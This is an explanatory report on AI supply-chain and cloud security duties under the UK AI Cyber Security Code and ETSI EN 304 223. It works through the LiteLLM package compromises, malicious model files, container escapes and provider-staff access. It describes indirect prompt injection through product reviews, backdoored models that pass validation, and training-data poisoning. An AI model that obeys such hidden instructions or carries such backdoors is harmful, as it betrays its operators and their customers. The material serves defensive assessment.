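# Supply-chain and cloud vulnerabilities in AI security assessments, and the disclosure of unresolved threats to users

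## Two duties: assessing dependencies and disclosing unresolved threats

AI supply-chain security covers the parts of an AI system that its maker did not build: software libraries, trained models, datasets, and the rented computers it runs on. A weakness in any of these can become a weakness of the whole system. The main reference texts are the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and a European standard that grew out of it, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). Both contain a duty to assess outside components and suppliers, and a duty to warn others about threats that the developer cannot remove.

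A small online shop might want a chatbot to recommend products and track orders. The shop pays a model company for access to a model instead of training its own. Access is through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A programmer at the shop connects the chat window to the model with an open-source library, which is published code that anyone can use and change. The chatbot runs on servers that the shop rents from a cloud company.

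The shop cannot inspect the model's training data, has probably not read the library's code, and will never visit the data centre. Its customers see only a chat window. The first question is who should check each part. The second is who should tell the customer if the model company knows that an instruction hidden in a product review can take control of the bot, and cannot fix it.

### Roles

DSIT divides the people and organisations around an AI system into five groups, and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, keeps the same five.

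| Role | Who holds it | In the shop's case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whoever creates or adapts an AI model or system | The model company, and probably the shop |
| System operator | Whoever embeds or deploys an AI system in its own infrastructure, or does so for a customer under contract | The shop |
| Data custodian | Whoever controls permissions for the data and its integrity, or sets the policies for its use | The model company for training data, the shop for order records |
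| End-user | An employee or consumer who uses the system | Customers and shop staff |
| Affected entity | A person or technology that the system touches only indirectly | Someone whose address a customer types in for a gift |

The first row includes "probably" because the shop's role is ambiguous. According to DSIT, an organisation that only uses third-party AI components is likely to be a system operator, while one that creates an AI system for its own use is likely to be a developer. The shop does some of both. It did not train a model, but it created a new AI system by writing the bot's instructions, choosing the library and connecting the model to its order database. The definition of a developer also covers anyone "adapting" a model or system. DSIT explains in its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) that it added this word with the open-source market in mind, but the wording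 is not limited to that market.

On this reading the shop is both developer and operator, which DSIT expressly allows. A business with a single programmer therefore takes on the developer's provisions on documentation, audit trails and testing as well as the operator's. ETSI notes that developers can be "providers" under the EU AI Act, that operators can be "deployers", and that an operator who changes a system can become a provider too.

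The list of roles drew more objections than most of the draft. Of the 109 people and organisations who answered a consultation question about it, 62% agreed and 29% did not, and the most common request was to add more groups. DSIT renamed the draft's "data controller", because that term already has a meaning in data protection law, and added the "affected entity". The new entity's definition is clumsy because, read literally, it covers people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, which would include nearly everything. DSIT presumably meant those affected indirectly, since the respondents who prompted the change had mentioned consumers affected by systems that others create or use.

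DSIT considers a company unlikely to be in scope if it sells models or components but does not develop or deploy them.

### Threats, assessments and what is left over

A security assessment is a structured examination of what could attack or break a system, which controls exist and whether they work. Both texts use the term in their provisions on testing without defining it. They do, however, define risk assessment as the process of identifying, analysing and mitigating potential threats to a system's security or functionality.

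Most assessments start from a threat model, a written account of what the owner wants to protect, from whom, and the routes an attack could take. The shop's might fit on a page. The shop wants to protect its customers' addresses, its order records and the secret key that gives it access to the model. The likely attackers are fraudsters, who could get in through text typed into the chat window, a product review that the bot reads, a tampered update to the library, or a stolen password for the cloud account. Three of those four routes involve something the shop did not make or does not control.

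The glossaries in both texts place threat modelling in a system's design and development phases, but the provisions apply it more broadly. Under 3.1.1 of the Code, developers and operators repeat the exercise whenever someone adds or updates a setting, at any stage of the system's life. This broader version is the relevant one for a chatbot that gains new functions every few months.

A threat is something that could happen. A risk is that threat weighed by how likely it is and how much harm it would do in a particular system. The official companion to the Code has a good illustration. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, considers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, so that the model follows them. He rates it high for a chatbot used in recruitment and low for one that summarises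 internal documents. The weakness in the model may be identical in the two cases. (A small retailer with a shopping chatbot is also among the guide's worked scenarios. DSIT commissioned it from Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos.)

Residual risk is the risk left after all the chosen controls are in place. If the shop lets its bot look up orders but not change them, a hidden instruction in a product review can no longer trigger a refund. The instruction might still make the bot send a customer to a fake payment page, and that is part of the residual risk. The weakness in the model that makes this possible is an unresolved threat, meaning a known threat that the developer cannot remove, or has decided not to remove, before release.

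DSIT acknowledges that some risk will always remain despite controls. Its 2024 draft referred to "a level of risk", while the final Code refers to "a higher level of risk". The Code doesn't state what the risk is higher than, though the natural comparison is with ordinary software.

### From guidelines to European standard

Both duties come from the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in November 2023 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and 21 other agencies. The guidelines make the provider of an AI component responsible for security because users, including companies that build on the component, often lack the visibility or expertise to judge its risks. Where a provider cannot mitigate a risk, it should tell users further down the supply chain what they are accepting and advise them on using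 the component securely.

DSIT turned this advice into a draft code and published it for comment in May 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. It planned to introduce a voluntary code for the UK, then develop a global standard based on it. The consultation ran until 9 August and drew 123 responses. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the plan, 80% agreed with it, 11% opposed it and 9% did not know. That support is solid, but it came from people who chose to respond, and it was for the two-part plan. Some opponents thought a new standard unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the security requirements mandatory immediately.

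Respondents were less happy with the level of detail. Of the 107 who answered, 45% said the draft gave organisations enough detail to work with, 32% said it did not and 23% did not know. DSIT described the 45% as "a majority", though it was less than half. It kept the provisions short and offered the implementation guide to those who wanted more detail.

The final Code, published on 31 January 2025, is voluntary and has 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. It applies to all AI systems except those that academics build purely for research and never deploy.

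ETSI published its version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It then put the text through the longer procedure for a European Standard, which involves the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries, and adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. The national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard. Some moved quickly, and the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), became valid on 31 December 2025.

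The deadline applied to standards bodies, and a company can ignore the standard unless a law or contract makes it binding. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents EN 304 223 as a way to support the cyber security provisions of the EU AI Act, but the standard's entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no related directive or regulation.

The Code and the standard are very close in substance. Provision 3.2 of the Code, on unresolved threats, matches provision 5.1.3-2 of EN 304 223 word for word, and ETSI's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". The UK government has promised to update the Code to mirror the standard, but as of May 2026 DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page that hosts the Code, listed no changes since the day of publication. The provision numbers below are the Code's.

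### "Shall" and "should"

Both texts follow the drafting conventions of standards bodies, which give modal verbs specific meanings. In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "may" something that is possible. ETSI forbids its drafters to use "must" except in direct citation.

The Code is voluntary, but DSIT expects any organisation that seeks to adhere to it to meet at least every requirement marked "shall". An organisation can therefore claim to follow the Code without doing anything marked "should". Under Provision 2.7, a developer or operator that works with an external provider shall carry out due diligence, meaning a background check before relying on the provider, and should ensure that the provider itself follows the Code. So the shop has to check its model company, but it can still use one that doesn't follow the Code.

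### The duties in outline

*Cyber security and systems safety*, a short note on the Code by the law firm Ashurst, condenses both duties into two sentences. It says that security assessments should take account of vulnerabilities in the supporting infrastructure and the supply chain, including the cloud, and that end-users should learn of any threats that developers cannot resolve. This is a fair summary of the Code's aims, but it is misleading about who has to do what for both duties.

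No single provision matches the first sentence. The duty to assess dependencies is spread across provisions under five of the 13 principles: on external components and providers (2.4 and 2.7), on outside parties who are responsible for a risk (3.3), on cloud contracts (6.6), on the software supply chain and the re-testing of released models (7.1 to 7.3), and on testing before release and deployment (9.1 and 9.2). These provisions differ in strength. Due diligence on a provider and testing are both a "shall". Obtaining assurance that an outside party can handle the risks it is responsible for is a "should", as is having a cloud contract that supports compliance with the Code's infrastructure requirements. DSIT added the contract provision only after respondents pointed out how much depends on cloud companies. Because it is only a "should", the shop could look into its cloud company, sign the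 standard contract without reading it, and still meet every "shall" on the list.

Only provision 3.2 contains the duty to disclose. The developer tells the system operator about AI security threats that the developer cannot resolve, so that the operator can include them in its own threat model. The operator then tells the end-users. Ashurst's summary leaves out the operator, and so gives the impression that developers warn the public directly.

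DSIT's May 2024 draft called for unresolved threats to be disclosed to operators and end-users together. There is a good case for the change to telling operators first and having them inform end-users. A model company often doesn't know who is using a shop's chatbot, and only the shop knows whether the bot can issue refunds or just look up parcels, which determines how much the threat matters. The drawback is that if the shop ignores the model company's notice, or doesn't understand it, the customer isn't told about the threat.

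The chain of warnings also doesn't start with every supplier the shop uses. Provision 3.2 covers AI security threats and begins with developers, meaning those who create or adapt AI models and systems. That definition clearly covers the model company, but probably not the maintainers of a library that only passes messages between a chat window and a server, or a cloud company that rents out plain servers. DSIT has a separate code for software vendors. A reseller between the model company and the shop also has no duty under the Code to pass a warning along. The shop will know only what these suppliers choose to publish and what its own assessment finds.

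## How outside software, models and data bring in weaknesses

An outside component can weaken an AI system because its maker overlooked a flaw or because an attacker put something harmful into it. Either way, whoever installs the component usually cannot easily detect the problem. In the shop's chatbot, this applies to the library, the rented model, the product reviews the bot reads and the tool that looks up orders.

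### Software packages

Programmers usually add a library by putting its name on a list. A package manager, a program that fetches published software, then downloads it from a public index. For Python, the main language of AI software, that index is PyPI. The library has its own list of packages it needs, and those packages have lists too. The package manager downloads everything on these lists, so a programmer who chose one package can easily end up with dozens.

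Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured how far these lists extend. For each job that software does in an AI system, such as cleaning the data, running the training or serving the finished model, they had a language model suggest open-source projects. They kept only those whose use in production they could confirm from a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog. The 48 remaining projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Once package managers have followed every list, the total comes to 11,508 packages. The projects themselves contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages beneath them contain another 309 million, nearly four times as many, for a total of about 392 million.

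No company is likely to run exactly this set of projects, and the shop would need only a few of them. But the count leaves out the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components, as well as anything a program uses only while running, such as graphics drivers. The figure is rough, but no plausible correction would make the code short enough for a team to read. Of the projects' own 82.6 million lines, 51 million belong to shared infrastructure, such as container and monitoring software, that data collection, training and serving all use. An attacker who compromises that infrastructure can reach every stage at once.

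A package normally runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it. If the shop's programmer installs a malicious one, its code can read the model key, the database password and anything else that program can open. Package scanners typically compare the installed versions with a list of known flaws, so they miss a malicious version that an attacker published an hour ago.

The library that connects the shop's chat window to its model could well be LiteLLM, an open-source model gateway, which is software that routes an application's requests to one or more AI models and holds the access keys. LiteLLM translates requests for more than 100 models into one common format. *Three's a Crowd* (2026), by the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz, reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments, based on Wiz's own data.

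In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the one Mistral AI offers for accessing its models. LiteLLM (2026) explained that the malware could not get into its gateway because the gateway sends requests directly to Mistral's service and never installs that package. Leaving out a dependency is one of the strongest defences, but attackers had already got in through the gateway's own build tools two months earlier.

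### March 2026: a compromised scanner

A build pipeline is a chain of automated programs that test a programmer's source code, bundle it and publish it as a package on PyPI. The pipeline holds the credentials for publishing. An attacker who obtains them can publish a package that differs from the source code, and a reviewer who studies the source will find nothing wrong. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), an article on Mozilla.ai's blog, warns about this mismatch, using LiteLLM as its example.

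LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates the compromise of Trivy to 19 March 2026. A group called TeamPCP claimed the campaign. LiteLLM's pipeline installed Trivy automatically, so it received the compromised version, as did everyone else who installed it that way. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces these releases to a token, a password for programs, that leaked through the compromised scanner.

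Both versions collected credentials (cloud logins, database passwords, keys to AI services) and sent them to the attackers' server. As Willison (2026) pointed out on the day in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded part of the package, whereas installing 1.82.8 was enough to run it.

Sources disagree on how long the packages were online. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, say in *Security Townhall Updates* that PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives at least two hours. Sonatype puts the package's downloads at three million a day, which at an even rate is roughly 83,000 in 40 minutes and 250,000 in two hours. Those totals cover all versions, so the number of malicious copies downloaded was presumably lower.

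LiteLLM said that customers who ran the gateway from its official container image, a ready-made bundle of a program and everything it needs, were safe. The image pins its dependencies to exact versions, so it does not pick up newer ones. The pipeline would probably have been safe too if it had used a fixed, known-good copy of Trivy.

### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

The second compromise began on 27 May 2026, when somebody at LiteLLM mistakenly published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and identified the exposed keys as needing revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, according to the company's own account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026).

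The key gave access to the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents propose changes to code on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its source. The platform needed a GitHub token to do this, and LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted one from the account that owns the company's whole GitHub organisation. On 10 October an attacker used the key to take the token and gained control of every company repository. From there the attacker collected two engineers' tokens.

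The attacker tried to make the release system build from a different repository but couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to turn off the protection. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) notes that the substitute repository belonged to an account called "Berri-AI", which differs from the real "BerriAI" only by a hyphen.

Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the office approves it. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one for each step. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have allowed the attacker to remove the rule anyway, so relaxing it probably did more to make the attack harder to notice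 than to make it possible.

Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported it at 12:06, but LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because the team first had to wake the people with access to them.

Official container images and signature checks, which had helped or might have helped in March, would not have protected customers in October. The images now carried the malware too, and the release had a genuine signature because LiteLLM's own pipeline had built and signed it.

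Revoking the key in May would have closed this way in, and a token that could only propose changes would have limited the damage. Neither fault was in the gateway's code. After March the company had hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway, as LiteLLM announced, and had fixed a number of flaws in it, but the October attacker didn't need any of those flaws.

### Measured harm and estimated exposure

The numbers in circulation about the two incidents count different things.

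| Incident | Figure | Whose count | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | More than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines | CloudSEK | Possible exposure, reconstructed afterwards |
| March | 433,909 files, including 118,829 data dumps from build machines, tied to 2,488 business domains | Hudson Rock | Contents of an archive that the company found |
| October | About 49,000 downloads | Wiz | Copies of version 1.107.0 |
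| October | Stolen cloud credentials in use within about four and a half hours | Wiz | Attacker activity |

CloudSEK, a security company, clearly warned that its estimate represents "reconstructed exposure, not confirmed compromise", in Open Source For You's wording. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) gives the estimate in its headline but mentions the warning only near the end.

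CloudSEK may have drawn its figures from the same archive as Hudson Rock, whose figures appear in eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. Hudson Rock's 2,488 domains are close to CloudSEK's 2,500 organisations, and its 433,909 files almost exactly match CloudSEK's 434,000 pipelines. If CloudSEK did use that archive, its "pipelines" may really be files, of which only 118,829 are dumps from build machines. One pipeline can also leave many dumps. The archive is still better evidence than an estimate, since it suggests that data from a great many companies ended up in the wrong hands, but it doesn't show how many of them were broken into afterwards.

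Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so the 49,000 downloads for October are not a count of victims. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, refers to tens of thousands of affected users, which a download count cannot support. The firmest finding is that the attacker tested stolen Amazon cloud credentials the same day to see which AI models they gave access to. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, but this is weak reassurance because companies have good reasons to keep quiet.

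### Model files that can run code

A trained model consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, but some file formats can also hold executable code. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, allows a file to contain instructions that Python carries out while loading it. Those instructions run with the permissions of the program that opened the file, so a malicious model file can do as much damage as a malicious package. Cesarano and Monperrus write that in February 2024 researchers disclosed roughly 100 models with malicious payloads of this kind on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A newer format, safetensors, avoids the problem by storing the weights without any executable code.

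In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) examined whether people use models that a scanner has already flagged. They took 16,977 such models from a database that the security company Protect AI compiles by scanning Hugging Face, then searched public code on GitHub for each model's exact name. The database covers code that runs when a program loads the model, unsafe operations that run while the model is working, and backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave when it receives a particular input.

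Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the models, or 22%, at least once, with 21,313 references across 5,040 repositories. Some of these references are harmless. The most common name, with 976 references, belongs to a tiny model that Hugging Face publishes for automated testing. The labels come from automated scans and can be wrong, and a name in a file doesn't prove that a program loaded the model. But the search also missed programs that assemble the name while running, and it covered only public code. They describe the result as an approximation of potential exposure.

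To see how developers load these models, the researchers narrowed the material to 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding tests. They converted each file into a graph of how values move through the program, marked the flagged model's name in it, and used an algorithm to find the structures that recur around that name. In the simplest pattern, the programmer passes the name straight to a loading function. In others, the programmer first stores the name in a variable, passes it through a function of their own, or makes it depend on a condition. The conditions covered matters such as which model to load or whether a copy was already on the disk, rather than the safety checks one would expect there. The researchers found no pattern that checked the model file's origin or its hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents.

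They also compared the loading code with the specific flaw in each model. Of 554 relevant loading points in five frameworks, they judged 553 unsafe:

- 272 used functions that have no safeguard against code in the file.
- 261 used functions that have one, which the programmer had left out or turned off.
- 20 loaded models with unsafe operations through Keras or TensorFlow, without protection.

Separately, 48 loading points explicitly gave the model's repository permission to run its own code.

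The result of 553 out of 554 may overstate the risk, because the method treats a missing setting as unsafe without running the program, and the real effect depends on the default in the installed version. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, one of the main frameworks, has restricted by default what a model file can execute, so some of the 261 cases may be safe on an up-to-date machine. A newer version doesn't help where a programmer deliberately turned the safeguard off.

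Ordinary dependency scanners miss weaknesses in models because they read the list of packages, which doesn't include models. Hugging Face shows scan results on a model's web page, but a program that downloads the model by name never opens that page.

### Fine-tuned models

Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The new model starts from the parent's weights and often keeps its file format, and it can inherit weaknesses through either.

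One flagged model in Nguyen and colleagues' data, which sorts text by sentiment, has more than 655,000 downloads. Others fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which switched to the safetensors format. Across the whole dataset, 136 flagged models had 419 direct descendants, and the scanner flagged 43 of these too, or about a tenth. This may be an undercount, because the scanner hadn't examined most of the sentiment model's 24 descendants.

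Saving the same weights in a safer format fixes a format problem, but a backdoor in the weights themselves is harder to fix. Gu and colleagues demonstrated in 2017 that a maliciously trained model can pass standard validation and still produce the attacker's intended output on inputs the attacker chooses. It passes because validation measures performance on normal inputs, where a backdoored model does well. There is little evidence, though, that such backdoors spread through fine-tuning in practice. None of the 289 models whose flaws Nguyen and colleagues compared with the loading code had a backdoor flag.

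A model can also be derived from several others. Developers merge models by averaging their weights, or train a small model to imitate a large one, and the result inherits something from each source. A company that checks only the best-known source can miss weaknesses that came from the others.

### Training and retrieval data

Data normally can't run code, but it shapes what a model does, so an attacker can change a model's behavior by poisoning its training data. Cesarano and Monperrus cite work by Carlini and colleagues, who put the cost of a practical attack on a web-scale dataset at $60. In a separate experiment, Carlini and Terzis needed to contaminate only 0.01% of the training examples to install a backdoor in a model that learns by matching pairs, such as images and captions. These are demonstrations by researchers and don't show how often criminals poison data.

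Data can also cause problems without an attacker. If a supplier changes how it cleans its records or removes duplicates, the customer's next training run will use different data under the same name. Unless the customer recorded the state of the source at the time, nobody can reconstruct the difference.

Retrieval data consists of documents that a system looks up while it is answering, such as the shop's product reviews. Changes to it take effect faster than changes to training data because they require no retraining. That makes it a natural place for prompt injection, and hidden instructions there can make the bot do anything it has permission to do. A malware scanner won't help, since the malicious part of a review is a sentence in plain English.

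### Agent tools and plug-ins

An AI agent acts through other programs. The model writes a structured request, an adapter turns it into a call to a service, and the model reads the response. Each tool therefore adds code and permissions, as well as outside text that may contain hidden instructions.

In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) reports that Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The gateway's connection for agent tools, which uses a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, could also accept an arbitrary token as a valid login. Wiz confirmed this flaw on hundreds of gateways. An intruder can use either the operator's mistake of leaving a default key in place or the supplier's faulty login, and an operator that checks only its own settings will miss the second.

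Even plug-ins that people add for safety can leak access keys. LiteLLM's gateway lets customers write guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. In a March 2026 incident report, the company disclosed that if a guardrail returned the full request, the gateway could log it with access keys in plain text. The model kept answering normally, so nothing would have prompted the operator to look for a leak.

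In LiteLLM's October compromise, the attacker got in through a platform for agents. The GitHub token on that platform was genuine and worked as designed, but it gave too much access. A vulnerability scanner had no flaw to detect.

### Four gaps in the usual defences

Ordinary software has fairly mature defences against tampering and breakage. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that these defences fall short for AI systems in verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability. They counted packages in 48 projects, but the count doesn't test this claim, which rests on individual cases and a mostly persuasive argument.

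A component is verifiable if an outsider can independently confirm that it is what its producer claims. With ordinary software, an outsider can recompile the source code and, if the project supports it, get a file identical to the published one. Two untampered runs of the same training procedure, however, produce different weights, because small differences in scheduling and rounding on graphics chips add up over millions of steps. A matching hash confirms that the file hasn't changed since the producer computed the hash, but it wouldn't reveal earlier tampering with the training. Cesarano and Monperrus propose checking the repeatable steps, such as data preparation and file conversion, by rerunning them and comparing the results, so that only the training needs another form of evidence.

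Versioning lets an operator save a working combination of parts and return to it later. Package managers do this with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package. But the parts of an AI system also depend on each other in ways that no lockfile records. A search index works only with the model that converted its documents into numbers, and a prompt may rely on how one particular model responds. The rented model is the hardest part to keep unchanged. On one test, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. An operator can restore an old prompt, but not a model that the provider has stopped serving. Dated model versions reduce this problem for as long as the provider keeps them available.

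Observability means that an operator can detect a change in behaviour and find its cause. This is harder with an AI system because it tends to keep running and give slightly worse answers, where ordinary software would often fail with an error message. Suppose the shop re-indexes its reviews, tightens a filter and edits its prompt within the same two weeks, and the recommendations get worse. Its dashboard will still show fast responses and few errors. To find the cause, the shop would need a record of which version of each part was used for each answer, and Cesarano and Monperrus found no mainstream serving software that keeps one.

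Traceability means that someone can list everything a component came from and everything that came from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images, contained 1,008 items of child sexual abuse material. The makers of Stable Diffusion and other image generators had trained their models on the dataset. The Observatory recommended withdrawing such models where feasible, but nobody could produce a full list because no software linked the dataset to the models trained on it. Nguyen and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. To trace their flagged models, they had to combine a scanner's database, a GitHub search and the family information on Hugging Face, which model makers fill in themselves and often leave incomplete.

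## How cloud services and other infrastructure fail

The packages, models and data in an AI system depend on supporting infrastructure, meaning computing, storage, network, identity and monitoring services. Most production systems combine an organisation's own equipment with outside services, according to Cesarano and Monperrus. An organisation that rents services leaves much of the security work to the provider and has few ways to check whether the provider does it well.

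### Who secures what

Cloud companies share responsibility for security with their customers under what they call a shared responsibility model. Elivanova (2025), in *Privacy in Responsible AI*, found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all divide these responsibilities in the same way. The provider secures the buildings, the network and the underlying hardware and software. The customer looks after its data, decides who has access, configures the security settings of its applications and keeps its use of the service within the law.

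The division of security work between a cloud provider and its customer is clear enough for a rented server. It is less clear for AI services, because one company may make the model and another may own the computers. The customer's share of the work also shrinks as it rents more of the system.

The shop could get its model in four ways. It could buy a server with a GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI computation) and run an open model on it. It could rent such a server and run the model there. It could use a managed AI platform such as Amazon Bedrock, where the cloud company runs a catalogue of models and customers call them from their cloud accounts. Or it could keep sending requests straight to a model company's API, as it does now. The table shows the usual division of responsibility, though contracts vary.

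| | Own hardware | Rented servers | Managed AI platform | Model through an API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Shop | Cloud company | Cloud company | Model company or its cloud host |
| Isolation | Shop, usually with no outside neighbours | Cloud company between rented machines, shop inside its own | Cloud company | Model company and its host |
| Identity | Shop | Cloud company runs the login system, shop assigns the rights | Cloud company runs the login system, shop assigns the rights | Model company issues the keys, shop guards them |
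| Logs | Shop has all of them | Shop has its own software's logs and a record of account activity | Shop has whatever the platform offers | Shop has its own record of requests and answers, plus usage figures |
| Model version | Shop | Shop | Shop picks from a list that the cloud and model companies control | Model company, which may offer dated versions |
| What the shop can't see | Flaws inside the chips | The host machine, its other tenants and the cloud company's staff | All of that, plus the software that serves the model | All of that, plus where the model runs and what has changed around it |

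A shop that owns its hardware is in charge of almost everything, but a business with one programmer would probably do the work worse than Amazon does.

A single model API can depend on several companies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company serves its Claude models through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and runs them on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. An operator that calls Claude may therefore depend on a cloud company it has no contract with.

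### The customer's own mistakes

Much of the software for running AI models is new, and small teams often put it directly on the internet. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), written by developers of security-testing tools at the Chinese technology company Tencent, describes the risks. Anyone who finds a model server that requires no login can use its GPUs for free, copy the model or tamper with it. If the machine also runs a workflow tool that executes code, the intruder can run programs there. If a web server accidentally exposes a configuration file, that file can contain the organisation's API keys for the model companies it uses.

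Ordinary vulnerability scanners miss much of this. Some have no entry for the product. Others can't determine whether the installed version is out of date, because AI projects number their releases irregularly. For example, builds of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, have names like "b7824", which a scanner designed for version numbers like 2.3.1 may misread. A missing password is a configuration problem, so updating the software may not fix it.

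Wiz's scan of LiteLLM gateways covers only one product, but it suggests that open doors are common.

Over-broad credentials make such mistakes much more harmful. If the shop's bot can only read reviews and look up orders, a thief who steals its credentials can do no more than that. But if the programmer gave the bot administrator rights to get rid of an error message, the thief gets the whole cloud account, possibly including the backups. This is why the cloud logins that attackers stole through LiteLLM were dangerous. A request with a stolen key looks much like the customer's own request to the cloud company, which has done its part under the shared responsibility model by checking the key.

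The shop can limit the damage by giving each program its own identity, using credentials that expire within hours, and setting a spending cap on its model account. Large cloud companies already offer all the features these steps require.

### Broken isolation between customers

GPUs are expensive, so cloud companies often put several customers on one machine. They can separate the customers with virtual machines, each of which has its own operating system and behaves like a separate computer. They can also use containers, which start faster and use less memory but share the host's operating system. A flaw in that shared operating system can expose every customer on the machine.

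Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* documents a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. The toolkit sets up this access by running a helper program with full rights over the host machine. The helper took some of its settings from the container, whose contents the customer controls. A malicious customer could use those settings to take over the helper and then the host. If other customers shared the host, the attacker could read or change their data and models.

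Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 through Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, and Wiz published the details two days later. Until the bulletin came out, customers of managed platforms could not have known about the problem. Afterwards, they had to rely on the platform to install the fixed version, while operators that ran the toolkit on their own or rented servers could check the version number and update it themselves.

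Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments (The Hacker News, 2025). This figure includes environments whose data other customers could not easily have stolen, because an attacker must first get a malicious container onto the same machine. That is easy on a platform that runs any customer's containers and much harder on servers used by only one company. Such a company would mainly have to worry about running a malicious container image from the internet. Wiz adds that whether a server is reachable from the internet should not affect its priority for patching, since the attack arrives inside the container.

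Wiz sells cloud security, so it has an interest in alarming people, but NVIDIA confirmed this flaw and fixed it. Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit in 2024, and had used container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at the hosting companies Replicate and DigitalOcean. These were researchers' demonstrations and don't show that criminals have done the same.

Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and recommends separating customers with at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. Customers can avoid sharing a physical machine by renting a whole one, which costs more.

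### Access by the provider's own staff

A provider has to give some employees the access to repair its service, and they may be able to misuse that access. The clearest recent cases involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. If xAI's explanations are right, an employee could change the behaviour of a public product without needing approval from enough colleagues.

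Restricting staff access can also make problems harder to investigate. When Claude's answers got worse in August 2025, Anthropic says the bugs were harder to find because its privacy controls limited how and when engineers could look at users' conversations, particularly ones that users had not submitted as feedback. The company later moved somewhat in the other direction with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it required 30-day retention of customers' data so that it could investigate jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. This may well make the model safer, but it also leaves a month of conversations that a dishonest employee or an intruder could read.

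#### Do safeguards for model weights cover the host's staff?

Model companies are also customers of cloud companies and have the same problem, but the asset they have to protect, their models' weights, is more valuable. A competitor that copies the weights gets a finished model without paying to train it.

In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that increasingly capable models require, Anthropic committed to making certain models highly protected against non-state attackers who try to steal the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that it has done so. The argument has three steps:

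1. A company's weights are at most as secure as the computers that hold them, and those belong to its cloud hosts.
2. The policy covers theft by corporate espionage teams, which includes teams at the hosts.
3. Anthropic could probably not withstand an attack by such a team, so it is probably in breach of its policy.

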